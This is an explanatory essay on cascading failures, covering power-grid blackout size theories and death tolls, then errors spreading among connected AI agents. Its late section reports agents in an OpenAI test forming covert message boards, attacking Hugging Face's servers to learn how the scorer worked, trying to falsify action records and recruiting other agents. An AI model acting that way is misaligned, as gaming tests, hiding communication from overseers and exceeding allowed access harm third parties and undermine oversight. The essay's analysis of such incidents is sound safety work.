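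Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, questioned this after analysing 19 years of data. They found the number of blackouts varied with the season, and the times between blackouts did not follow the exponential distribution expected of random events with a constant rate. In 2016 Carreras and colleagues replied that the times do fit random events if the rate changes slowly. They added that the timing of the triggers does not show whether the grid is near a critical point, which seems right, since storms arrive regardless of the grid's state.

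However, their longer record weakened part of the original evidence. They measured memory with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 when there is no memory. For load lost, the exponent was 0.60 in the eastern interconnection and 0.46 in the western, so any memory was mild in the east and undetectable in the west.

Nesti and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. In the 2000 US census, the exponent for city populations was 1.37 ± 0.08, close to the 1.31 they found for blackouts. When line failures split a grid into islands, the island that contains a very large city is likely to be short of power by an amount proportional to the city's demand. In a sum of quantities with such a heavy tail, the largest one tends to dominate, so the largest city determines the size of the largest blackouts.

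In the limiting case where one city uses all the power, their result is a short formula:

Load shed = r × (n − k)/n × D

Here D is the city's demand, n is the number of places on the grid, all of which can generate power, and k is the number of places, including the city, that are still connected to one another after the cascade. In normal operation, each line carries a fraction r of its emergency limit, called the loading factor.

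Nesti and colleagues illustrate the formula with a grid of one city and five towns. Suppose the city needs 2,400 MW and r is 0.9. The city generates 600 MW itself, and each town generates 360 MW. Four of the towns have a direct line to the city. The fifth is farther away and sends its power through the other four, 90 MW to each, so each direct line carries 450 MW. The emergency limits are 100 MW for the lines from the far town and 500 MW for the direct lines.

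When one direct line fails, the town at its end has to send its 360 MW back towards the far town, over a line with a limit of 100 MW. That line trips and the town is cut off. The far town's 360 MW then divides among its three remaining lines at 120 MW each, which is also above their limit, and they trip one after another until the far town is cut off too. The city still has its own 600 MW and the output of three towns, a total of 1,680 MW, so it must shed 720 MW, or 30 percent of its demand. With n = 6 and k = 4, the formula also gives 0.9 × 2/6, or 30 percent.

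A small change in r can double the demand lost. If r is slightly below 0.75, the far town's three remaining lines can carry its power, the cascade stops after one town, and the city loses 12.5 percent of its demand. If r is slightly above 0.75, the city loses 25 percent.

In this theory, concentrated demand acts like a hazard inventory. The city's demand limits the loss as the contents of a tank would, even though it isn't harmful material, because the load shed is always a fraction of D. If the theory is right, the footprint of a large blackout depends on demand concentrated in one place, which may be far from the line that failed.

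Some of the evidence supports this theory. When Nesti and colleagues gave the cities in a simulated grid similar sizes, the heavy tail disappeared. In a model of the German grid with a loading factor of 0.7, nearly 98 percent of blackouts split the grid only once, whereas a branching process would produce many small losses. Janicka, Sloothaak and Vlasiou later proved the result in *Scale-Free Cascading Failures* (2024) for every connected network, provided that the cascade breaks the network apart.

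The match between the exponents is less convincing than it looks. Nesti and colleagues cite the 2016 study as evidence that the average blackout has a finite size, but that study's exponents for customers, 0.82 to 0.92, imply an infinite average and are well below the exponent for cities. The German model had fewer than 600 places and did not reproduce the power law. The researchers explain that a grid with fixed cities needs about 10,000 places before the tail appears. A single city also cannot account for most of the people affected in the largest real blackouts. The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people, while New York City had a population of about 8 million.

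The two theories differ on what engineers can change. In the city-size theory, the exponent depends only on the cities, and a stronger network merely lowers the probability of a large blackout by a constant factor. Cutting r from 0.9 to 0.7 would make blackouts above any given large size about 30 percent rarer, if the grid still split in the same places. Nesti and colleagues therefore favour local generation and storage that would help customers get through a blackout. But when Kornbluth and colleagues gave every line in their simulations more than 120 percent spare capacity, the distribution changed from mostly very small or very large blackouts to an approximate power law with an exponent of at least 1. This suggests that a stronger network can do more than lower the probability of large blackouts by a constant factor.

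Both mechanisms may contribute, along with storms. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet fully explained where the power law comes from.

### How much of its interconnection each blackout took

If an interconnection's size determined how severe its blackouts were, the largest interconnections should have lost the most load. The table compares the major blackouts of 2003, 2006, 2012 and 2025. India has two rows because its grid collapsed on two consecutive days.

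| Blackout | Load lost | Load of the whole interconnection | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 14 August 2003 | about 61,800 MW | roughly 600,000 MW | about 10% |
| Continental Europe, 4 November 2006 | about 17,000 MW | about 274,000 MW | about 6% |
| India, 30 July 2012 | about 38,000 MW | 75,000 to 80,000 MW | about half |
| India, 31 July 2012 | about 48,000 MW | about 76,400 MW | about 63% |
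| Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | about 31,500 MW | roughly 270,000 MW | roughly 12% |

The last row uses the 2006 total for continental Europe as a rough guide, although the interconnection has gained members since then.

The largest interconnection lost the most load, but the smallest lost more than continental Europe did in either of its blackouts. India's interconnection was less than a third of the size of Europe's, but on the first day it lost about eight times as large a share of its load as Europe did in 2006, and on the second day about ten times. The Indian blackouts also affected more people per megawatt lost than the European ones, because the average Indian used much less electricity than the average European.

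In these five blackouts, the maximum possible loss was a poor predictor of the actual loss, which ranged from 6 to 63 percent of that maximum. The loss depended more on what happened after the first failures, such as whether load shedding worked and where the grid split. Because the five were chosen for their severity, they can't show how likely such blackouts are.

Interconnection can still turn a regional blackout into a much larger one. India's Eastern grid went dark on 31 July 2012 because it remained connected to the north. If the two had been separate interconnections, the blackout would have been smaller by the Eastern grid's entire load. The size of an interconnection limits how far a failure can spread, and a larger one creates more chances for a healthy region to be left connected to a failing one when the grid splits.

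### Whether there is a best size

In *Does size matter?* (2014), Carreras, Newman and Dobson, who also analysed the North American records, tried to find the size at which the dangers of connection begin to outweigh the benefits. They used the OPA model to compare single connected networks with groups of separate 100-node networks that had the same total number of nodes. A node is a point such as a power station or a substation. The largest comparison was between one network of 1,600 nodes and sixteen of 100.

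The connected networks had fewer blackouts because a region short of power could draw on more generators by more routes. The average share of load lost per blackout was almost the same as in the separate networks. But the probability of a large blackout fell exponentially with size in the separate networks, whereas it followed a power law in the connected network of 1,600 nodes.

Carreras and colleagues calculated risk by multiplying the probability of each blackout by its cost. They assumed that a blackout's duration is proportional to the load lost, so its cost grows with the square of that load. The connected network's advantage over separate networks was greatest at a size that depended on how likely an overloaded line was to fail. That size was about 230 nodes when the chance of failure was 7.5 percent, about 330 at 3.7 percent, and about 1,900 at 0.9 percent. Above that size the advantage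 shrank, and eventually the separate networks became less risky, which happened at around 1,000 nodes when the chance was 3.7 percent.

According to Nextgov's *How the U.S. Power Grid Is Like a Big Pile of Sand* (2014), Newman gave the best grid size as 500 to 700 nodes, and the western US grid has more than 16,000. By that measure the western grid is more than twenty times too large, but the number of nodes depends on how much detail a model includes, and researchers have represented this grid with networks of several sizes. Newman's range therefore does not translate directly into a geographic area or a number of megawatts.

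The assumption about cost matters even more. The connected networks had fewer blackouts with the same average loss, so they lost less load overall. If cost were proportional to load lost, connection would have been better at every size compared. There is a best size only because the assumed cost grows faster than the load lost, and using the square of the load may overstate that growth. In a 2016 study, the same researchers assumed that duration grows with the square root of the load lost, which gives a cost exponent of 1.5 and should favour larger grids.

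In *Time to Rightsize the Grid?*, Fairley presents the argument over interconnection as a trade-off between large blackouts and the benefits of steadier frequency and power trading. The model's simulations include only one benefit of connection, which is fewer blackouts. They do not represent changes in frequency or put a price on trade, so they underestimate what a country would give up by leaving an interconnection.

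Another model has an optimal number of links between networks rather than an optimal network size. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2012) models two networks in which an overloaded point passes its load to its neighbours, as in a sandpile. Adding a few links between the networks made the largest cascades in each one rarer, because each could pass some of its load to the other. Adding many links made large cascades more common again, because more cascades spread from one network to the other and the new links let the whole system hold more load. In a real grid, an overload can shift load to distant points as well as neighbours, so operators can't use this model's optimum to decide how many lines to build.

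The city-size theory gives less reason to expect a best grid size. In this theory, joining two grids leaves the power-law exponent unchanged, whereas in OPA connecting the grids produced the power-law tail. The theory's formula for the probability of a large blackout includes the number of cities, which rises when grids join. It also includes the chance that a failure cuts the largest city off from much of its supply, which may fall as the city gains more supply routes. The theory does not establish which effect is larger in general.

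A smaller interconnection limits how far a failure can spread, but also how much help it can get from its neighbours. The Texas interconnection is much smaller than the eastern and western ones, and only direct-current ties connect it to them. A winter storm in February 2021 left Texas short of generation, and according to Salvaña and Tangonan, about 4.5 million customers were without power at the peak. The ties kept the shortage from pulling down neighbouring grids, but they were too small to import much power.

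Carreras and colleagues suggest that a grid made of tightly connected regions with weak links between them might combine the advantages of both. Direct-current ties can provide such links, and larger ones would have let Texas import more power without synchronizing its grid with its neighbours'. However, these ties need expensive converter stations at both ends. The Iberian blackout also showed that a tie helps in an emergency only if its controls are set to respond.

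### Why operators kept enlarging interconnections

India enlarged its interconnection after the 2012 blackouts by synchronising the Southern grid with the rest of the country at the end of 2013. The south was short of power, and its direct-current links limited how much it could import. The new alternating-current lines let more power flow south and all five regions share reserves. They also exposed the south to loss of synchronism with the north, which it had avoided in 2012.

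Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania switched interconnections for political reasons. Since Soviet times they had belonged to one whose frequency Russia controlled, and they feared that Russia could use this against them. In February 2025 they disconnected from it, ran on their own for about a day, and then joined the continental European interconnection through Poland. Both interconnections are large, so the switch is not evidence that they thought larger was safer. But they chose to share reserves with the rest of the continent when they could have stayed on their own. The Iberian blackout happened on the same interconnection less than three months later and did not spread to them.

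## How many people blackouts kill

The size of a blackout, measured in megawatts or customers, is a poor guide to how many people it kills. India's blackout of 31 July 2012 affected 620 million people, according to 6abc's *Electricity grids fail across half of India*, yet Asia Society's *Why India Has Experienced the World's Largest Power Blackout* (2012) states that there were no known reports of casualties. The Texas outages of February 2021 affected a small fraction of that number and probably killed hundreds.

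### How a loss of supply kills

Most deaths in a blackout happen because something that needs electricity stops working. Even a gas furnace usually needs power for its fan and controls, so homes can lose heat. The Texas outages came during a hard freeze. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, of which 161 were from hypothermia, and 125 of those victims were 60 or older, according to Insurance Journal (2022). In summer the danger is heat, because fans and air conditioners stop.

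Home ventilators, oxygen machines and nebulisers also stop once their batteries run down. In New York City, 7.6 percent of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, and in some neighbourhoods the share is nearly 17 percent. Dialysis patients can miss treatment because clinics need both power and water.

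People also die of carbon monoxide poisoning when they use generators, grills or stoves indoors to replace the lost power. In a University of Houston survey reported by The Texas Tribune (2021), a quarter of those who lost power heated their homes with a gas oven or stove, and 8 percent used a grill or smoker indoors. Texas officials counted 19 deaths from carbon monoxide.

Other deaths happen because help is slow to arrive. In the New York blackout of August 2003, ambulances took longer, pharmacies closed and some mobile phones stopped working, according to Fox News. Firefighters freed hundreds of people from lifts. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* adds that water pumps stopped in buildings of more than six floors, so frail residents had to go without water or climb the stairs.

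Many of these deaths are recorded without any mention of the blackout. If a man dies of a heart attack after climbing twenty floors in the dark, the doctor records a heart attack. Researchers therefore estimate **excess deaths**, the number of deaths above what they would expect for the same days based on earlier years. This estimate includes deaths that weren't attributed to the blackout, but it also includes deaths from anything else unusual that happened at the same time.

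### New York in 2003

In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) applied this method to daily deaths in New York City from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, day of the week, season and long-term trends. On 14 and 15 August 2003, accidental deaths were 122 percent higher than their model predicted (95% confidence interval 28 to 287) and other deaths were 25 percent higher (12 to 41). They estimated about 90 excess deaths in total, including 12 from accidents and 38 from cardiovascular causes. The city's health department had attributed only six deaths to the blackout.

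That is about 11 deaths per million residents. Applying the two confidence intervals to the deaths in each group gives a rough range of 5 to 19 per million. Mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of August, so the blackout did not merely hasten deaths that would have occurred within days. But the estimate comes from two days in one city, and New York's many lifts, subway trains and tall buildings make its death rate a poor guide to the rate among the other 40 million or so people who lost power.

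### Spain and Portugal in 2025

*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) covers regions with about 55 million people. It compares deaths in the week of the blackout with predictions from the best-performing of three statistical models trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024. Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted over the first three days, with a 95 percent credible interval of 28 to 300. The affected part of Spain has about 45 million people, so that is 3.7 deaths per million, with an interval of 0.6 to 6.7. Portugal had six more deaths than predicted, with an interval from 65 fewer to 73 more, which is compatible with no effect.

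Nearly all of Spain's excess deaths came on the two days after the blackout. Over the full week, the excess fell to 72 deaths, and the interval included zero. Some very frail people may have died just a few days early, although adding four more days of ordinary variation would also make a real effect harder to detect. The paper gives the three-day rise as 2.4 percent, but the 167 excess deaths over those days are nearly 5 percent of the roughly 3,480 deaths that Spain's official monitoring system expected.

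That system gave a similar but less certain result. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reported 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with an interval from 35 fewer to 330 more. Of 162 days in the same weeks of spring across six years, eleven others had a larger three-day excess. An excess of this size therefore occurs about once every fourteen days without a national blackout. García-García and colleagues found most of the excess among people aged 65 to 84, whereas Konstantinoudis and Riou found it mainly among women aged 85 and over.

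Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of the eight involved fires or carbon monoxide, which are easy to connect to a blackout. The true toll in Spain was probably higher than seven, but the evidence does not show by how much.

### India in 2012

Nobody appears to have estimated excess deaths from India's blackout. It trapped more than 250 coal miners underground for several hours, but all got out, according to IBTimes UK's *India Blackout*. The known toll is therefore zero per million. At Spain's rate, the blackout would have killed about 2,300 of the 620 million people affected, and at New York's about 7,000. Roughly 12,000 people in a population of that size died on any ordinary day, and India registered many deaths late or not at all, so even thousands of extra deaths could have escaped notice.

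There are reasons to expect a lower rate than in Spain. Northern India had short power cuts almost daily, and Associated Press (2012) described hospitals with generators and wealthier homes with backup systems powered by truck batteries. Operators also restored power to the most important customers early. On 31 July, essential services had power again after two and a half hours and Delhi after eight and a half, according to World Nuclear News' *Blackout a wake-up call for India*.

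### Texas in 2021

After cold disabled power stations of every type in Texas, the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered up to 20,000 MW of load shedding to prevent a collapse, so the outages were not a completed cascade. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), by staff of the US energy regulator and others, says the shedding lasted nearly three consecutive days.

The state's count of 246 includes only deaths that a medical examiner or similar official recorded as linked to the storm. Svitek (2022) reports that the state classed 148 as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible. At least some were unrelated to the outages, including most of the 22 deaths on icy roads. BuzzFeed News (2021) compared all deaths in Texas with the number expected based on deaths from 2015 to 2019. After subtracting COVID-19 deaths, it estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February, with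 a range of 426 to 978. KUT (2022) reports that Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who advised on that analysis, later raised the figure to 814 but called it "very, very preliminary".

A toll like this required both the outages and the cold, and it is hard to divide the deaths between them. Karlinsky told High Plains Public Radio (*Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout*, 2022) that neighbouring states had bad weather but no comparable rise in deaths, and he concluded that the outages caused most of the deaths in Texas. The comparison supports him, although the cold was not identical across the region. Excess-death estimates also miss smaller disasters. BuzzFeed News found no clear rise in deaths after Hurricane Harvey, which killed about 100 people in Texas in 2017.

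Deaths per million depend heavily on how many people lost power. FERC reported 4.5 million people in a press release (2021), but The Texas Tribune's *At least 57 people died in the Texas winter storm* (2021) gives nearly the same number for homes and businesses, most of which hold several people. In the University of Houston survey, almost 70 percent of people on a grid serving 26 million lost power, which is about 18 million. The 702 deaths come to 39 per million using the survey's figure, or 156 per million using FERC's. The estimate of 18 million is more plausible, even though it comes from an online survey of 1,500 adults.

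### Why duration matters more than extent

The table compares restoration times and death rates. It includes Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid in September 2017 and BuzzFeed News estimated 961 excess deaths over about six weeks. That figure also includes people killed by the storm itself.

| Outage | Time without power | People affected | Excess deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|
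| Continental Europe, 2006 | under 2 hours | more than 15 million households | no estimate |
| India, 30 July 2012 | up to about 16 hours | 370 million | no estimate |
| India, 31 July 2012 | up to about 20 hours | 620 million | no estimate |
| Portugal, 2025 | up to about 12 hours | about 10 million | 0.6 (−6.5 to 7.3) |
| Spain, 2025 | 99 percent of demand restored within 19 hours | about 45 million | 3.7 (0.6 to 6.7) |
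| New York City, 2003 | half a day to just over a day for most | about 8 million | about 11 (roughly 5 to 19) |
| Texas, 2021 | 42 hours on average, up to four days | about 18 million | 39 (24 to 54) |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | weeks to months | about 3.3 million | about 290 in six weeks |

The death rate rises with the length of the outage but shows no sign of rising with the number of people affected. A blackout that reaches twice as many people for the same time should therefore kill about twice as many. But there are only five estimates, and the table overstates the effect of duration alone because the two longest outages came with a severe freeze and a hurricane.

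Nursing homes offer a better comparison, because some lose power in a storm while others nearby keep it. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma in 2017. Residents of homes that lost power had 24 percent higher odds of dying within a week, and 12 percent higher odds within 30 days, than residents of homes that kept it. All of them had been through the same hurricane, although the homes that lost power may also have had worse wind and flooding.

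A blackout's harm grows faster than its duration because people and hospitals rely on stored supplies, which protect them only for a limited time. Suppose 1,000 people depend on breathing machines whose batteries last between 4 and 12 hours, spread evenly across that range. A three-hour outage leaves none of them without a working machine, and a six-hour outage leaves 250 without one. A ten-hour outage is less than twice as long as the six-hour one but leaves 750 without one, three times as many.

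Other stocks last longer. A well-insulated house stays warm for some hours, a water tank may last a day, and a hospital may have generator fuel for several days. The NYC Health Department found that 58 percent of residents had a torch and three days of food and water. Some stocks also depend on one another. A hospital can order more diesel, but the depot needs power to pump it and the driver needs working roads. In Texas, almost half the people on the main grid lost running water, and three-quarters had trouble getting food.

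When operators must shed load for a long time, they prefer to rotate the cuts, so that more people lose power but each outage lasts only an hour or two. Officials had told Texans to expect rotating cuts, but those who lost power were without it for 42 hours on average. Sharing the same shortage among more households, for a few hours at a time, would probably have killed far fewer people. A complete collapse of the Texas grid could still have been worse than the load shedding, because it would have required a black start in freezing weather.

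A blackout's extent still indirectly affects the death rate, because help comes from places that have power. When a cut cable left 70,000 people in Berlin without electricity for more than a day in 2019, the city moved nursing-home residents elsewhere, according to *Patients' views of the healthcare services during power outages*. The outage also affected a unit with 23 seriously ill patients. Neighbouring districts could take people in because they still had power. In a blackout the size of Spain's, the nearest hospital with a normal supply may be hundreds of kilometres away.

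### Would a year without power kill most people?

The best-known claim about a very long outage is that it would kill up to 90 percent of Americans within a year. It comes from the debate over electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth, which could damage electronics and grid equipment over a wide area. At a congressional hearing in July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described a then-unpublished novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which nine-tenths of the population die in the year after such an attack. He asked William Graham, who chaired Congress's commission on the threat, whether this was realistic, and Graham answered that it was in the correct range. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, later repeated the figure and applied it to severe solar storms as well.

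Graham reasoned from how many people the land could feed. He said that the country had no experience of losing its infrastructure, and that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could probably survive in a basically rural economy. This was a judgement, and he did not calculate deaths from hunger, disease or cold. It seems too pessimistic about food production, since the United States had more than 120 million people in 1930, when only about one farm in ten had electricity. But those farmers had horses, local mills and skills that most farmers today lack, and a modern city holds only a few days' food.

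The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, disputed that a pulse could cause such an outage. In 2019 it concluded that a pulse could black out several states but not the whole country, and that recovery would take about as long as after other large blackouts if utilities protected their equipment against the first part of the pulse. Utilities would have to pay for any stronger protection, so the institute had a stake in the conclusion. Its findings address how likely a year-long outage is, but not how many people one would kill.

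The closest real case is Puerto Rico, where some customers waited almost a year for power after Hurricane Maria. Its government adopted a George Washington University estimate of 2,975 excess deaths in the six months after the hurricane, or about 900 per million people. But ships and aircraft brought food, fuel and generators from a mainland that still had electricity, and many residents left the island. A country that lost its whole grid for a year would have much less outside help, so its death rate could be many times higher than Puerto Rico's. No recorded outage is similar enough to estimate how many times higher.

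## How failures spread between connected AI systems

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions such as running a program or sending a message. Agents often work in groups, where one agent's output becomes another's input, and many of them run on the same model or the same cloud services. A failure in one place can therefore spread to many others, as in a power grid. This can happen in four ways. An agent can pass on an error that other agents build on. Agents can copy a message or a method from one another and pass it on. Many systems can share one faulty model or software update. When a service fails, its work can move to the services still running and overload them.

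A shared faulty update is a common-cause failure, whereas the other three routes can produce cascades.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

An agent that receives a report from another agent often has only the text to judge it by, so a false statement looks like a true one. Whether errors build up along a chain of agents depends on how often each agent adds errors and how often it corrects them.

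Suppose each agent turns a correct report into a wrong one 5 percent of the time and corrects a wrong report 20 percent of the time. After the first agent, 5 percent of reports are wrong. The share rises to about 12 percent after the third agent and 17 percent after the seventh. It never passes 20 percent, because at that level the agents correct as many reports as they spoil. If they corrected nothing, 30 percent would be wrong after seven agents and the share would keep rising towards 100.

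Researchers study these rates by planting an error and following it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) ran chains of two and three agents 250 times each, which gave 1,250 responses to check. It also ran chains of five and seven agents to see whether errors level off or return. Among other things, it measured how often later agents corrected a false claim and how often they made it worse.

A group of agents can fail to correct an error before it spreads to every member. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested six software frameworks for building groups of agents, giving the first agent in each group a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end. Some of these groups included agents whose job was to review the others' work.

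The layout affected how the error travelled. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. Where an agent read messages from several others, repeated mentions of the error reinforced one another. If each mention has an independent chance b of passing on the error, an agent that sees k mentions has a 1 − (1 − b)^k chance of adopting it. With b at 30 percent, that chance rises to 66 percent with three mentions and 83 percent with five. But the mentions are not independent evidence, since all of them go back to the same notice.

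The experiment was a severe test because the researchers put the error in the first agent's system-level instructions, which agents normally treat as reliable. An ordinary mistake might spread less. An agent that repeats an outdated notice may also still complete its task. Still, the result shows that adding a reviewer is not enough. A reviewer that sees only what the other agents wrote can check whether their work is consistent, but not whether the data source has moved.

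Builders of such groups would like to know in advance which agents matter most. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to an error in its input, then combines these responses along the group's workflow to predict how far an error will spread. In tests with several models and workflows, the method captured how strongly errors spread relative to one another, which helps in comparing designs but does not predict a failure rate. Experiments on recovery suggested that builders could also use it to find where an improvement would help most. Language models did the automated grading, so the results depend partly on how well those models recognise errors.

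In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) recommend two other safeguards, but they list both as open research problems and do not report testing either. The first is to add checkpoints, so that a planning agent does not trust a model's output until the output passes certain tests. Outputs with high uncertainty could go to a person instead. The second is to check conclusions by independent methods, which would address the weakness of reviewers that share the other agents' information.

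### The message board at OpenAI

In a fixed workflow, an error can travel only along connections the designer made between agents. Content that agents copy and send on can travel much further, because each recipient may become a new sender. If each copy leads to more than one further copy on average, the propagation rate λ is above 1. Security researchers have shown in test environments that language-model agents can pass harmful instructions to one another in this way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists cascading security failures as a risk.

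An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows copying on a large scale outside such an experiment. The company was running at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit known flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared an internal store of software packages and began using it to leave messages for one another. Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a colleague from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and over 70,000 messages and files.

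About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they ran commands in 41 of the company's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents' immediate aim was to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

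Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. The larger increases came later, as OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. Because the growth in participants came partly from these launches, it overstates how fast existing agents drew others in.

The attack gives better evidence of spread. Early on 11 July, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in it. Then one agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and another reproduced the result and posted it. Hundreds of agents dropped other work, and participation rose above 90 percent, though some may have taken part only briefly. The participants' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group. At least one agent declined after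 reasoning that the activity was malicious.

Agents also adopted one another's working methods. They developed shared terms for pausing a job or vetoing an action, and they assigned one another work. One coordinating agent sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents acted as recruiters, persuading others to run experiments that would give the group useful information but probably ruin the recruited agents' chance of passing the test.

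A mistake also spread through the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not simply submit it, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. This belief came from their reading of a published paper about the test, and agents already on the board passed it on to newcomers. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

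### Copying or a shared cause

Some of what the agents had in common came from their shared models and training rather than from each other. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It later found that training had also rewarded the use of improvised channels between agents. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed to lack essential context, and suggests that this was because they were the same or similar models doing the same or similar tasks.

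The agents were in similar circumstances, too. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

Earlier events support the view that a shared tendency mattered. Agents had built similar message boards in May and June. On 6 July OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the package store, which erased the old messages, but by 8 July agents had started new boards. One appeared about five hours before the main board, and the main board's founder did not know about it. Erasing the messages had not removed the agents' tendency to look for such a channel. Most likely, similar training and impossible tasks made many agents ready to cooperate, and they then got a particular plan from the board.

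Many of the failures did not spread. Most of the agents in the test never joined the board. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, but only about 7 percent did so, and METR found only small trials of it. Separately, agents placed altered software in the package store, where other tests could have picked it up, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other test ran it. Agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never entered a released version.

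The attack ended, but not because of any safeguard designed to stop failures spreading between agents. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down, but does not know what it was. Because so many agents stopped together, it is impossible to tell from the records whether removing only the coordinators would have been enough to stop the attack. By then, the attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

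OpenAI had received warnings, as E.ON Netz did before the European blackout of 2006. On 27 June a monitoring tool led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the run. After discovering its agents' connection to the attack on 20 July, OpenAI blocked the test and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. It later shut down the research model.

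Both accounts are limited, OpenAI's because the company was reporting on its own failure, and METR's because OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that the team relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and made errors that the team did not catch for some time. The counts are therefore approximate, but the team traced a sample of 100 messages and concluded that its records covered well over 95 percent of the investigated agents' activity on the board by authorship.

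### One faulty update on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers running its software. The file led the software to read a 21st value from a list that held only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many could not restart properly until someone deleted the file by hand. The crashes disrupted hospitals, banks and emergency call centres, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

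None of these computers made another crash, though so many failed so quickly that the event looks like a cascade. They would have crashed even if every connection between them had been cut once the file had arrived. A computer that was switched off throughout those 78 minutes was safe, whatever happened to the machines around it. Anyone who estimated λ from the crash times alone would have mistaken a shared defect for extremely rapid spread.

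The crashes then led to cascades. Delta's system for assigning crews could not keep up with the changes after its computers restarted, so the airline kept cancelling flights when others had largely recovered. The common cause determined how many computers crashed, but the length of passengers' delays also depended on the links between Delta's systems.

The two kinds of failure need different defences. Cutting links between computers can stop a cascade, but it does nothing for computers that already have the same faulty file. A company can limit that damage by releasing updates in stages, which CrowdStrike began to do for such files after the outage. If CrowdStrike had stopped after sending the faulty file to 1 percent of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed.

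Many AI products run on a few foundation models, which are general models that companies adapt to different uses. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that a minor defect in such a model can reach every setting where companies use it. They cite evidence that models that behave badly in one way, such as writing insecure code, tend to behave badly in unrelated tasks too. In a mild example from April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, users found it excessively flattering, and the company withdrew the update within days.

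A shared model can leave the average number of failures unchanged while making large failures far more likely. Suppose 100 companies each depend on a model that fails on one day in a hundred. On average, one company has a failure each day, whether they use 100 separate models or the same one. With separate models that fail independently, the chance that ten or more companies have a failure on the same day is less than one in ten million. If they share a model, all 100 have a failure at once on one day in a hundred.

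Two companies that buy different AI products may still rely on the same supplier further back in the supply chain. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), notes that models depend on a long chain of data, software libraries, hardware and cloud providers.

### When surviving services take on too much work

Suppose ten servers share a job equally and each runs at 80 percent of its capacity. If two fail, the other eight run at 100 percent. If a third fails, the remaining seven have 14 percent more work than they can handle. Something similar happens when one of two parallel power lines trips. Computers can make the overload worse, because a program that gets no answer often sends its request again, which adds to the work waiting.

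Both effects occurred in the outage at Amazon's cloud business on 19 and 20 October 2025. In its published account, Amazon traced the trouble to DynamoDB, a database service in Northern Virginia. Two copies of a program maintained the database's internet addresses. One was running late and put an old set of addresses into use. The other then deleted that set as out of date, so other systems could no longer find the database.

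Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but serious problems continued until about fourteen hours after the outage began. The service that rents out virtual machines kept records of its physical servers in the database, and many of these records expired while the database was unreachable. When the database returned, the service had so many records to renew that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Engineers broke the cycle by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system.

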